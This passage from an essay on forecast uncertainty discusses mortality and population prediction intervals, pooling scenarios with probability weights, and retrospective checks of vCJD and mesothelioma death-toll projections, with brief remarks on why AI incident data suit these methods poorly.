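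Intervals built from past forecast errors have a smaller advantage for short forecasts. Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, forecast weekly deaths in 23 countries up to two years ahead. Their 95% intervals from past errors covered 91% of outcomes, compared with 93% for a standard negative binomial model. But the standard model's 93% combined too little coverage in winter (85%) with too much in autumn (99%), because the model ignored how much flu seasons vary. The intervals from past errors covered 89% in winter and 94% in autumn, and had the better average score.

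### Adding up the years

All these intervals are for single years, but many uses of mortality forecasts depend on a run of years. An insurer that sells an annuity, for example, pays out for as long as the customer lives. Shang and Haberman calculate that underpricing 10,000 twenty-year annuities for 80-year-old women by 0.1% would cost an insurer A$1.6 million, if each paid A$20,000 a year.

In the five-count example, an error in the estimated rate carried over from year to year. In a random walk, the yearly shocks carry over too. Suppose a forecast has 1,000 deaths in each of the next two years, and deaths follow a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 100. The first year's error is e₁. The second year starts from wherever the first ended, so its error is e₁ + e₂. The error in the total is therefore 2e₁ + e₂, and its variance is

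4 × 100² + 100² = 50,000.

If the forecaster simulates the two years separately, the variances are 100² and 2 × 100², which add up to only 30,000. Using one-year misses for both years gives 20,000.

| How the forecaster draws the errors | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a two-year path | 224 | 1,632 to 2,368 | 90% |
| Separately, each at the right horizon | 173 | 1,715 to 2,285 | 80% |
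| Separately, both from one-year misses | 141 | 1,767 to 2,233 | 70% |

The problem grows with the length of the forecast. Over five years, separate draws at the right horizons would give an interval about half as wide as it should be, so a nominal 90% interval would cover about 61% of totals.

Shang's 2025 bootstrap draws the forecast errors at each horizon separately. This works for the single-year intervals it was designed to produce, but adding up its simulated years would make the total's interval too narrow. Drawing whole runs of errors fixes this. If the forecast made in 1990 was 10 too low after one year and 25 too low after two, those two errors should stay together. Otherwise a simulation might pair the first error with one from a forecast that was 20 too high, and the two would partly cancel. Whole runs also handle the opposite case, in which a bad year tends to precede a good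 one and separate draws would make the interval too wide. The forecaster then adds up each simulated path and takes percentiles of the totals.

A related mistake is to treat a chart of yearly intervals as a range for the whole path. Chan, Li and Ng, in *Time-Simultaneous Fan Charts*, simulated future death rates for men aged 60 in Australia and New Zealand. Fewer than half of the simulated paths stayed inside the 90% intervals in every year. The paths and the intervals came from the same model, so model error caused none of this shortfall.

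### What AI incident data lack

Mortality suits these methods because nearly every death in a developed country is registered, usually soon after it happens, and deaths are unambiguous to count. AI incident records have neither advantage, so resampling their past forecast errors would mix errors in predicting harm with errors caused by how incidents are recorded.

The mortality series are also long. Sweden's starts in 1751, and demographers who distrust data from before 1950 can discard it and still have over 70 years. The hackathon team had three one-year forecast errors and no five-year errors. A forecast made from AI incident data up to 2021 would now give one run of four errors, and later starting points would give shorter runs that overlap with it. Such a short record also can't support six age patterns, or their equivalent for kinds of harm. It can support little more than one shared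 trend, and in the 2025 study the 80% intervals from the version with one shared trend covered only 56% to 60% of outcomes for men.

A less obvious difference is that mortality changes slowly. The Lee–Carter model works on a log scale, so it could handle recorded incidents growing by 55% a year if that rate were steady. But the trend changed around 2021, and a few years of data can't show how often such changes happen. Duerst and Schöley argue that anyone who expects future errors to differ from past ones should have to give reasons. That seems a fair default for mortality, but for AI the reasons are easy to give because the systems and their uses are changing so quickly.

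Wars and pandemics interrupt even mortality trends. Shang's 2016 method gives unusual years zero weight when estimating the age patterns, which made both forecasts and intervals more accurate for the UK. This is sensible for forecasting ordinary years, but the unusual years could account for most of the harm in an AI total.

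## Population: forecasts that depend on a scenario

A death toll also depends on population size, and therefore on births and migration. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, note that demographers mostly extrapolate mortality from past trends, whereas forecasting fertility and migration takes more judgement. For decades, official agencies handled the uncertainty by publishing high and low variants of their main forecast, without saying how likely the population was to fall between them. Researchers have since found ways to assign probabilities to such ranges, but they disagree about whether scenarios should have probabilities.

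### High, medium and low

The United Nations (UN) publishes a medium population projection for every country, along with high and low variants. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (Raftery, Alkema and Gerland, 2014) describes how the UN produced these variants. They are based on the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. The high variant adds half a child to the medium forecast of this rate in every future period, and the low variant subtracts half a child. The UN used the same half child for every country, however predictable its fertility was, so the range between the variants has no stated probability.

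In Egypt, the fertility variants happen to lie close to the limits of an 80% interval that Raftery and colleagues estimated from data. The method does not ensure this for other countries or for population size.

*Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2003) describes how the statistician Juha Alho tried in 1997 to work out what probability the UN's range for the world population in 2025 could have. Alho gave a probability distribution to a forecast from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), and treated the UN forecast as the same forecast on the condition that family planning programmes succeed. For the UN range to have a 75% probability, the programmes would have had to cut the variance by at least 42%, which Alho thought far too much to believe. If they didn't reduce the variance at all, the range would have a probability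 of at most about 62%, assuming normal errors and the same centre.

Adding up the high and low variants for several countries gives too wide a range for the total, just as adding up the end points of yearly intervals does. Suppose the variants for each of ten countries lie 10 million people either side of the forecast and form a 90% interval. Adding the high variants together, and the low variants together, gives a range of plus or minus 100 million. If the countries' errors were independent, the 90% interval for the total would be plus or minus 32 million. With a correlation of 0.7 between countries, it would be plus or minus 85 million.

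Lutz and Goldstein list two more faults. Many variants change only fertility, as if mortality and migration were certain. They also follow smooth paths with no baby booms or busts, though a boom can fill the schools even when the total population stays inside the range.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Climate researchers had the same argument in public in 2001 and 2002. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had used 35 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over a century. It called the scenarios "equally sound" and declined to say which were more likely. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Projections* (O'Neill, 2003) sets out the positions researchers took.

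Stephen Schneider wanted experts to give the scenarios probabilities. He argued that policy makers will judge the likelihoods anyway, and that without guidance each will do it differently and probably worse. Mort Webster and colleagues added that the only open questions are who will assign the probabilities and when. They preferred specialists in decision analysis, who have methods for controlling the known biases in expert judgement. Once the scenarios have probabilities, a forecaster can pool them into one distribution.

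Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the IPCC scenarios, thought that assigning probabilities to emissions scenarios was both infeasible and inappropriate. Emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology, farming and diets. Forecasters would need a probability distribution for each of these and for how they affect one another, and the result would appear more expert than it was. Planners can still use scenarios without probabilities to look for a policy that works tolerably well in all of them.

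O'Neill proposes leaving the scenarios unweighted but giving a probability distribution within each one. For example, economic growth over the coming decades is hard to forecast partly because nobody knows whether trade barriers will rise or fall. In a scenario where they fall, there are fewer possible futures to consider, so a judgement about growth is easier to defend. This seems right, although it leaves the reader with the hardest judgement, how likely each scenario is.

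Lutz and Goldstein report that some statistical agencies object to probabilities of any kind. The agencies complain that a 95% interval suggests more knowledge than anyone has, and that most users ignore even the high and low variants. Lutz and Goldstein reply that users may ignore the variants because nobody can say what the variants mean. They accept the complaint about precision, and say that agencies should present the ranges as indicative and dependent on the model.

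### The United Nations adds probabilities

Demographers asked the UN for probabilistic projections as early as 1986. The method that Raftery and colleagues developed for the UN is based on how fertility has fallen in most countries, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again until it is below 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run. Most countries had at most 12 five-year periods of data, too few for stable estimates of the curve's five parameters. The model therefore assumes that each country's parameters come from one worldwide distribution, so that estimates for countries with little data also draw on data from other countries. It simulates 2,000 future paths for fertility and 2,000 for life expectancy, and calculates the population that follows from each pair.

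To test the model, the researchers fitted it to data for 1950 to 1990 and forecast the next 20 years for 159 countries. They found the intervals reasonably well calibrated, which is encouraging. But all 159 tests cover the same two decades, so their errors may be related, just as the homeowners claims shared bad years.

By the 2022 edition of *World Population Prospects*, the UN took its medium scenario from the median of several thousand simulated paths (*WPP2022 Methodology*, 2022). The next edition added probabilities for migration, which the earlier model had treated as known. The UN still publishes scenarios alongside its prediction intervals.

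The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that the world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN attributes the change partly to unexpectedly low fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China. The earlier figure could still have been sound, because a sound 30% probability has up to a 37.5% chance (0.30 / 0.80) of reaching 80% as evidence comes in.

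The probabilities depend heavily on the model. In the 2014 version, once fertility had fallen and begun to recover, it drifted back towards 2.1 children per woman in every country, closing half the gap in about 30 years on average. In 2024 the UN put the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1% for 24 countries with very low fertility and populations already past their peak. Scenarios are suited to the question of whether fertility eventually recovers, and *Long-term population projections* (2024) uses them, with separate projections for fertility that stays low and fertility that rebounds.

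Two US demographers have tried a much simpler way to get a range. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *A new approach to probabilistic population forecasting with an application to Estonia*, take an existing forecast and borrow the width of its interval from a standard time-series model:

1. Divide each past year's population by the country's land area to get its density.
2. Fit an ARIMA model to the densities and forecast them. For Estonia in 2050, it gives 25.3 people per square kilometre, with a 95% interval of 14.5 to 36.0.
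3. Express the limits as percentages of that forecast, here 42.4% either way.
4. Apply the percentages to the existing forecast. The US Census Bureau projects 970,580 Estonians in 2050, so the interval runs from 558,826 to 1,382,334.

Swanson and Tayman applied the method to the world's population and found ranges similar to the UN's but wider. This is a reason to doubt that the UN's intervals account for all the uncertainty, but it isn't strong evidence that they are too narrow, because comparing widths doesn't measure coverage. The method doesn't always give wider ranges. For King County in Washington State, which has about 2.7 million people, its intervals were narrower than a Bayesian model's, substantially so at 20 and 30 years.

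The Estonian model's intervals may also have the wrong width. The researchers say that its residuals are random, but their printout shows a correlation of 0.40 between one year's residual and the next, well above the significance threshold of 0.23. They also recommend reporting 66% intervals because 95% intervals are probably too wide to be useful. For Estonia, the 66% interval is 760,935 to 1,180,225, which looks more informative, but the forecast is just as uncertain. A government also cannot use a single time-series model to estimate what would happen if immigration doubled.

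### Sorting simulated futures

To answer such questions without giving up probabilities, Sanderson and colleagues simulate the whole range of futures and then sort them.

1. Set an average future path for fertility, life expectancy and migration in each of 13 world regions, and a standard deviation σ around it. Both rest on experts' arguments as well as data.

2. Draw a deviation from the average path for every year. Each deviation is a scaled sum of 31 random shocks u, one for that year and one for each of the 30 years before:

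ε(t) = (σ/√31) · [u(t) + u(t−1) + … + u(t−30)].

Neighbouring years share 30 of their 31 shocks, so a period of high fertility tends to last.

3. Link the regions. The researchers assumed correlations of 0.7 between regions for fertility and 0.9 for mortality, and none between fertility and mortality.

4. Calculate the population year by year, ageing each group, subtracting deaths and adding births and migrants.

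5. Repeat 2,000 times.

6. For each simulated future, average the world's fertility over 2000 to 2050. Sort the futures by this average and divide them into a low, a medium and a high third. Do the same for life expectancy.

7. Read off the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles within each group.

Among futures with medium life expectancy, the median world population in 2050 was 7.7 billion with low fertility (80% interval 7.0 to 8.3 billion) and 10.0 billion with high fertility (80% interval 9.0 to 10.9 billion), a difference of 2.3 billion. Life expectancy had a much smaller effect. Among futures with medium fertility, the median was 8.3 billion with low life expectancy and 9.2 billion with high life expectancy.

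These are scenario-conditional intervals, and they show something the UN's variants could not. Even someone who knew that fertility would be high would still face a range of almost 2 billion people. (The cut-offs between the fertility groups, 1.6 and 1.8 children, seem low when the UN puts world fertility in 2024 at 2.25, so the averages may not be weighted by population.)

The UN's estimate of 8.2 billion people in 2024 allows a partial check of the forecast. Interpolating between the forecast's figures for 2020 and 2030 gives a 2024 median of about 7.8 billion and an 80% interval of roughly 7.2 to 8.4 billion. The UN's estimate is in the upper part of that interval.

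Lutz and Scherbov (2002), in *Can Immigration Compensate for Europe's Low Fertility?*, ran 1,000 simulations of the population of the 15 countries then in the European Union. They sorted the simulations into thirds by fertility and by migration, making nine groups. The table gives each group's median population in 2050, in millions, with an 80% interval. The population in 2000 was 376 million.

| | Low migration | Medium migration | High migration |
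|---|---|---|---|
| Low fertility | 324 (299–352) | 344 (321–369) | 359 (334–385) |
| Medium fertility | 351 (327–372) | 372 (351–398) | 390 (366–412) |
| High fertility | 375 (349–408) | 402 (370–435) | 418 (389–450) |

Population decline is almost certain if fertility and migration are both low, since even the upper limit of the interval is below the population in 2000, and growth is almost certain if both are high. Migration has less effect on ageing. The number of people over 65 for each person of working age was 0.24 at the time. With low fertility, the median forecast for 2050 is 0.62 if migration is low and 0.57 if it is high. The intervals around these medians overlap heavily because future lifespans are uncertain.

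Sorting the simulations into nine groups leaves only about 111 in each, so the reported 10th percentile could easily be the 7th or the 13th.

Using the groups to judge a policy can also mislead. Sorting picks out futures with low fertility, along with anything that tends to accompany low fertility in the model. A policy that lowers fertility might not bring about those other things. Sanderson and colleagues assumed no correlation between fertility and mortality, which avoids the problem for those two. In a simulation of AI harm, futures with heavy AI use might also have better safeguards, and a forecaster who sorted by use would mix the two effects.

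### The IPCC's storylines

O'Neill used the same simulations to check the population figures behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios. The IPCC had grouped its scenarios under four storylines, A1, A2, B1 and B2, and gave each storyline a single path for population. A2, for example, describes a world of self-reliant regions with slow economic growth and high fertility. O'Neill's method has four steps:

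1. Describe fertility, mortality and migration in each storyline as high, medium or low, separately for industrialised and developing countries. A2 has high fertility and high mortality in both, with medium migration.
2. Turn the words into numbers. O'Neill took "high" to mean the top third of the simulations.
3. Keep only the simulations that match on every count. Their populations form the distribution for that storyline.
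4. Multiply each population path by the emissions per person in each of the IPCC's scenarios for the storyline.

For the A2 scenario, the 60% interval for world population in 2100 was 8.5 to 12 billion, and the 95% interval was 7 to 15 billion. The IPCC had assumed 15 billion, about 4 billion above the median. The IPCC's four emissions scenarios covered only 28 to 33 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100, all near the upper end of O'Neill's 95% interval of 14 to 32 billion.

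O'Neill calls the emissions figures tentative because they depend on the assumptions that the IPCC's scenarios within a storyline are equally likely and that emissions rise in proportion to population. The sample is also small. Only 32 of the 1,000 simulations matched A2, so a 95% interval for population leaves out less than one simulation at each end.

Of the simulations, 32 matched A2, 14 matched B2, and 7 matched the population assumptions that A1 and B1 share. These counts could be read as scenario probabilities obtained without asking anyone's opinion. On population alone, A2 would then be more than twice as likely as B2.

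O'Neill rightly puts little weight on these counts. If all the rates in both groups of countries were independent, each storyline would match only one or two simulations in 1,000. The counts are larger because the model assumes correlations between the rates. It assumes that fertility in different regions moves together, so high fertility everywhere is common (268 simulations), while medium fertility in rich countries with low fertility in poor ones is rare (62). Medium fertility everywhere is less common than high fertility everywhere (207), partly because a simulation can miss the middle band by being either too high or too low. Different assumptions about correlation would give different odds, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

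Together, the storylines match only 53 of the 1,000 simulations. Splitting simulations into low, medium and high thirds covers every simulated future, but a set of written storylines usually doesn't. Pooling storylines therefore gives a distribution only for the futures that someone thought to describe.

### Pooling the scenarios

Suppose a forecaster has a distribution for each scenario s, and a probability w(s) for each, with the probabilities adding up to one. The pooled distribution is a weighted mixture. If F(x|s) is the probability that the outcome is no more than x in scenario s, then

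F(x) = Σ w(s) · F(x|s).

In a simulation, this means choosing a scenario at random according to the weights, simulating one outcome from it, and repeating.

If scenario s has mean μ(s) and variance σ²(s), the pooled mean is μ = Σ w(s)·μ(s), and the pooled variance is

σ² = Σ w(s)·σ²(s) + Σ w(s)·[μ(s) − μ]².

The variance of a forecast that combines several scenarios is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between their means. Averaging the end points of the scenario intervals leaves out the variance between the means.

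Averaging the end points of each scenario's interval can fail badly. In an invented example, two scenarios are equally likely. In scenario A, the outcome has a mean of 100 and a 90% interval of 90 to 110. In scenario B, it has a mean of 200 and a 90% interval of 180 to 220. Averaging the end points gives 135 to 165. If the outcome is normally distributed in each scenario, that range covers only about 0.1% of outcomes. Pooling the two distributions gives a 90% interval of 92 to 216.

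Most of the pooled variance comes from the difference between the scenarios. The variances within them are about 37 and 148, which average 92, while the variance between their means is 2,500, or 96% of the total. The pooled standard deviation is therefore 51. Taking 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean would give limits of 66 and 234, which are too wide because the mixture has two peaks. Pooled limits should come from the percentiles of the simulated outcomes.

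Real scenarios often overlap, and then the error is harder to notice. Sanderson and colleagues divided their simulations into those with a world population above the median in 2010 and those below it, to show how a forecast made in 2010 might differ from one made in 2000. Each half has a probability of 50%. These are the percentages of simulations in each range of world population in 2050:

| Population in 2050 | Below median in 2010 | Above median in 2010 | All simulations |
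|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | 10.9 | 0.2 | 5.55 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 31.1 | 6.8 | 18.95 |
| 8 to 9 billion | 36.6 | 25.3 | 30.95 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 17.9 | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| 10 to 11 billion | 3.2 | 23.7 | 13.45 |
| Over 11 billion | 0.3 | 8.3 | 4.3 |

Every figure in the last column is the average of the two before it, as the mixture formula requires. Interval widths do not average this way. The 80% interval is 2.4 billion wide for the lower half and 2.7 billion for the upper half, but 3.1 billion for all the simulations. Averaging the end points would give a nominal 80% interval that is 2.5 billion wide and has a coverage of about 70%.

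The variance formula gives the right width. If we treat each half as normal and centred on its median (8.15 and 9.52 billion), the average variance within the halves is 0.97 and the variance between them is 0.47, in squared billions. The total of 1.44 implies an 80% interval 3.1 billion wide.

### Whose weights?

The weights in a pooled interval are opinion, which is the main objection to using one. A back-test can't show whether the weights were right, because the world will follow only one path. But the standard deviations in the IIASA simulations also came partly from expert argument, as did the correlations that O'Neill distrusted, so a forecaster who rejects all opinion would have to give up the scenario-conditional intervals as well.

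Evidence soon supported Schneider's reply that readers will supply their own weights. After the IPCC declined to weight its scenarios, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave each one the same probability and published a distribution for warming. Equal weights make a storyline more probable simply because modellers wrote more versions of it, so they aren't neutral. Taking the middle scenario as the forecast is worse, because it gives the others no weight.

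Still, the reply shows only that someone will choose weights. It doesn't show that experts will choose them well, and a pooled interval can hide a poor choice. How much that matters depends on how the weights compare with the tails of the interval. In the invented example, the pooled 90% interval changes with the probability of scenario B like this:

| Probability of scenario B | Pooled 90% interval |
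|---|---|
| 50% | 92 to 216 |
| 30% | 91 to 212 |
| 10% | 90 to 200 |
| 6% | 90 to 188 |
| 4% | 90 to 114 |

A 90% interval leaves out the top 5% of outcomes, so it excludes scenario B entirely if B has a probability of 4%, but not if it has a probability of 6%. Experts who gave B those two probabilities would report very different intervals, while experts who gave it 10% and 50% would report almost the same one. The objection is therefore strongest for severe but unlikely scenarios, which often matter most in a forecast of harm.

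A forecaster who can't defend any weights can instead report a range from the lowest limit of any scenario to the highest, which in the example is 90 to 220. Whatever the weights, this range has at least 90% coverage, provided that one of the scenarios occurs and the intervals inside them are sound. However, the range is wide, and one far-fetched scenario can make it useless.

Some decisions don't need a pooled interval. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) commends the actuaries of the US Social Security Administration for running a full set of financial projections for every population variant. It also advises that, when uncertainty is large, policy should lean towards avoiding the bad outcome instead of following the middle forecast. For that purpose, a scenario-conditional interval for the bad case is more useful than a pooled one, which might leave the bad case out.

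When a forecast has to give one range, it is best to publish the interval for each scenario, the weights and the pooled interval together, and to show how the pooled limits change with the weights. In the invented example, a reader who thought scenario B had a 4% probability instead of 6% could then see that the upper limit falls from 188 to 114.

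## vCJD and mesothelioma: two death-toll projections and what happened

A death toll can be as uncertain as a population forecast even when exposure to the cause has almost ended, because people may go on dying for decades afterwards. British researchers have made long-term forecasts of deaths from two such diseases. Variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD) is a fatal brain disease that people caught from beef infected with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), typically about 12 years before they died. Mesothelioma is a cancer usually caused by breathing in asbestos fibres, typically at least 30 years earlier.

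In 2000, the projected range for total vCJD cases was 63 to 136,000, and 178 people have died so far. A 2009 forecast of annual mesothelioma deaths among men was only about 4% below the average for 2012 to 2020. Mesothelioma has the longer delay between exposure and illness but had the better forecast, so the length of the delay can't fully explain the difference in accuracy.

### From 63 cases to 136,000

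Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Oxford published the vCJD range in Nature in August 2000. According to HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), which reproduces the journal's press release, they explored more than five million parameter combinations to find which death totals were consistent with the deaths so far. Roy Anderson, then an Oxford professor, later told Prospect that they had not known how infectious the beef was or how long the incubation period (the time from infection to symptoms) would be.

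Totals above 6,000, including the upper limit, were possible only if the mean incubation period was about as long as a human life. The press release gave no probability for this extreme assumption. The range covered only people with the MM form of the prion protein gene, about 40% of the population, because every patient tested by then had that form.

In 2001 epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine produced a much lower estimate, which Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reports as about 100 deaths a year and no more than a few thousand in all. The London model allowed for several million infections, but only with incubation periods so long that most infected people would die of something else first. Rival epidemiologists called this too optimistic. The article gives their own estimate as "closer to 136,000", but that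 figure was the top of their range.

Ferguson's team, by then at Imperial College, also considered what would happen if BSE had entered the national sheep flock. FWi's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* reports a range of 110 to 150,000 deaths. The team did not estimate the probability that sheep had BSE, so nobody could combine this scenario with the one for cattle.

The table compares the main forecasts with the official death count in the national surveillance unit's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (NCJDRSU, 2025). Except in the first row, the forecasts cover only future deaths.

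| Data used | Central forecast | 95% range | Deaths recorded by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths to 2000 (whole epidemic) | | 63 to 136,000 | 178 |
| Deaths to end of 2000 | | up to about 50,000 | 94 |
| Deaths to end of 2001 | | up to about 7,000 | 74 |
| Deaths to end of 2002 | 40 | 9 to 540 | 57 |
| The same, plus a tissue survey | 100 | 10 to 2,600 | 57 |
| Deaths to end of 2009, plus a tissue survey | 390 | 84 to 3,000 | 10 |

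### Why 56 deaths fitted almost any total

By the end of 1999, vCJD had killed 56 people. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone caught it in mid-1989, around the peak of exposure. If N people caught the disease and it kills a share F(t) of them within t years, the expected number of deaths by then is

N × F(t).

Early deaths, like a count of recorded incidents, show only the product of two unknowns, here the number of infections and the share that have already led to death. A few infections with short delays can therefore look the same as many infections with long ones. The table shows three invented epidemics and leaves out other causes of death. The delays follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards long delays, with standard deviations of the log delay of 0.29, 0.55 and 0.75.

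| People infected | Median delay | Deaths by end of 1995 | By end of 1997 | By end of 1999 | Deaths in 2002 alone | Deaths within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 12 years | 3 | 21 | 58 | 18 | 180 |
| 5,000 | 37 years | 4 | 19 | 55 | 46 | 4,100 |
| 100,000 | 120 years | 5 | 21 | 58 | 51 | 17,800 |
| Recorded | | 3 | 23 | 56 | 17 | |

Up to 1999 the three are almost identical, but their eventual tolls differ by a factor of 100.

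Resampling the early deaths could not have narrowed this range. With the 12-year delay, random variation in a count of 56 deaths gives a 90% interval of about 135 to 210 infections. With the 120-year delay, it gives about 75,000 to 118,000. Both intervals look reasonably precise, and the deaths give almost no reason to prefer either. Everyone in the data died within about ten years of 1989, so no resample can include a death after 30 years. A forecaster could refit the delay in each resample, but the answer would then depend on the curve chosen for delays longer than ten years.

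*Uncertainty due to model choice in variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease projections* (Bacchetti, 2004) found that several forecasts published in leading journals had upper bounds 100 to 20,000 times lower than those from other plausible models that fitted the data about as well. The crucial assumption was how the risk of death rises with time since infection. Bacchetti assumed an exponential rise, which fitted the deaths up to early 2002 quite well.

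Few people would have planned for the highest of these bounds, but Bacchetti seems right that the published limits depended at least as much on the choice of curve as on the data. Bacchetti adds that wider ranges would have made the papers less suitable for leading journals, so researchers may have had little incentive to look for them.

*Short-term projections for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease onsets* (Ghani, Ferguson and colleagues, 2003) lists three assumptions that affected the projections, in addition to the unknown incubation curve: how much infected beef people ate, how well the controls of 1989 and 1996 worked, and how susceptibility varied with age.

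### What the fall in deaths changed

In the invented table, 2002 is the first year in which deaths in the small epidemic differ clearly from those in the two large ones. Recorded deaths fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002, much as they do in the small epidemic. In two annual updates, modellers cut the upper limit for future deaths from about 50,000 to 540. They attributed the reduction entirely to the fall in deaths and the stable ages of the victims.

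For the 2003 update, the researchers made the number of deaths still to come a parameter of the model instead of using a bootstrap. They tried different values for it, refitting everything else each time, and kept a value in the interval if its best fit was not significantly worse than the best fit overall. They then widened the limits to allow for Poisson scatter. This method can find long-delay epidemics that fit the data, which resampling around one fitted delay would miss, but only among the shapes that the chosen curve allows.

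The central forecasts were close to the actual totals. For the next five years, the update projected 40 deaths (95% interval 8 to 138), and 42 people died. For the whole future it also projected 40, and 57 people have died so far. The model did not cover three of the 57, who caught the disease from blood transfusions, or one who had a different genotype, so the comparable total is 53. But the upper limit of the whole-future forecast, 540, was 60 times the lower limit, so a planner in 2003 couldn't rule out several hundred deaths.

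Adding a survey of infection made the forecast worse. Researchers had tested 8,318 stored appendixes and found abnormal prion protein in one. That is about 120 per million, or roughly 7,000 people in a population of 60 million, with a 95% interval of about 30 to 54,000. The update assumed that the positive sample came from someone with the MM genotype who would go on to develop vCJD. The central forecast rose from 40 to 100 deaths, and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600.

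The deaths fitted a small epidemic best, but the survey fitted a large one. Later surveys found abnormal protein in about one appendix in 2,000 to 4,000, including samples from before 1980 and from people born after 1996, when strict food controls were in place. A positive test is therefore a poor guide to how many people will become ill. More data helped only when it was clear how the data related to deaths.

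### The 2010 forecast and its successor

Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, also modelled blood transfusions and the other genotypes, and forecast 390 more deaths, with a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000. Only ten people have died since the start of 2010. The forecast runs to 2179, so the toll could in theory still reach the interval, but that would take at least 74 more deaths.

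Garske and Ghani could not estimate seven of the model's parameters from the data, including how easily transfusions spread the disease. For most of these, they treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which made very small values improbable. One of the seven was the susceptibility of people with the MV genotype, the most common in the population, relative to people with MM. Under this assumption, there was only a 0.7% chance that the relative susceptibility was 0.7% or less. A later study found that 0.7% was the most likely figure for the non-MM genotypes as a group.

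The forecast was also deliberately cautious. Garske and Ghani used the appendix survey but left out a larger tonsil survey with far fewer positive samples, because government advisers wanted the most precautionary figure. That choice may be sensible for blood safety policy, but the result was not a true 95% prediction interval.

In the later study, *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) weighted each set of assumptions about the other genotypes by how well it explained the single confirmed case outside the MM group, a patient who died in 2016. Their main model gives a 48% chance of no further cases and an average of 2.7 further cases.

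These figures are probably somewhat too low. Roberts and colleagues back-tested the MM part of the model by fitting it to earlier years and forecasting the rest:

| Fitted to | Forecast period | Cases forecast | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2006 | 2007–2023 | 6.8 | 18 |
| 1990–2008 | 2009–2023 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 1990–2010 | 2011–2023 | 1.6 | 6 |

All three forecasts were far too low, though their periods overlap. If 2.9 had been the right average, the chance of 12 or more cases would have been about one in 20,000. Some people had longer delays than the model's lognormal distribution allowed for.

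With a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, the average rises to 6.6 future cases. This version gives no chance of zero cases because it adds a fixed 1.9 cases in the MM group, although a Poisson count with a mean of 1.9 would be zero 15% of the time. If doctors also missed four past cases in the other genotypes, the average is 17.9. The choice of tail now changes the forecast by a few cases instead of many thousands.

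### Three forecasts of the mesothelioma peak

Britain has a register of every death since 1968 whose certificate mentions mesothelioma. Researchers have used it to forecast when yearly deaths would peak and how high the peak would be. *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) makes one such forecast and describes the 1995 forecast it replaced. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, produced the 2009 forecast, which appeared in a journal the next year as *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods* (Tan, Warren and colleagues, 2010).

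| Forecast | Deaths used | Forecast for the peak | Recorded yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995, men | 1968–1991 | 2,700 to 3,300 around 2020 | 2,091 (2011–2020) |
| 2005, men | 1968–2001 | 1,857 in about 2013 | 2,091 (2011–2020) |
| 2005, men and women | 1968–2001 | 2,133 (95% interval 1,950 to 2,450), 2011–2015 | 2,508 (2011–2020) |
| 2009, men | 1968–2006 | 2,038 (90% interval 1,929 to 2,156) in 2016 | 2,107 (2012–2020) |

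The first three averages come from HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), and the last from HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2025* (2025). Using an average slightly understates the error of the forecasts that were too low, because the peak year was higher.

The 1995 forecast was 29% to 58% above the average. It assumed that a man's age and year of birth affected his risk separately, so death rates would rise with age in the same way for every generation. In the 1990s, death rates rose more slowly with age for some later generations, presumably because those men were young when asbestos exposure fell.

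Hodgson and colleagues instead estimated the rise and fall of exposure, and their forecast for men was 11% too low. Their forecast for women was less accurate. They calculated female deaths as a fixed number plus 13.6% of male deaths, which gave a peak of 276 a year, but the actual average was 417. Women accounted for about a sixth of the deaths but more than a third of the error in the total forecast.

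The same study forecast about 65,000 deaths from 2002 to 2050. Based on HSE's figures, about 53,000 people had died by the end of 2024. More than 2,000 people still die each year, and that number is falling only gradually, so the total will probably pass 65,000 around 2031. The study's long-run total was unreliable even though its forecast of the peak was within about 15%.

The 2009 model has been more accurate. A straight line between its forecasts for 2020 and 2030 gives 1,783 male deaths in 2024, and HSE's provisional count is 1,771.

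### How the 2009 model made its intervals

In simplified form, the model makes the death rate at each age proportional to

Σ (exposure in a past year) × (years since then − 10)^2.42,

with extra weight for years in which men of that generation were of working age. An exposure 40 years ago therefore counts about 14 times as much as the same exposure 20 years ago. This is why deaths around 2016 depended mostly on asbestos use in the 1960s and 1970s.

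Tan and colleagues fitted the model with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which does much the same job as refitting in a bootstrap:

1. Start with one set of parameter values and propose a small random change.
2. Accept the change if it fits the recorded deaths better. If it fits worse, accept it only some of the time.
3. Repeat. The first 20,000 steps are a warm-up, and the next 35,000 give a sample of plausible parameter values.
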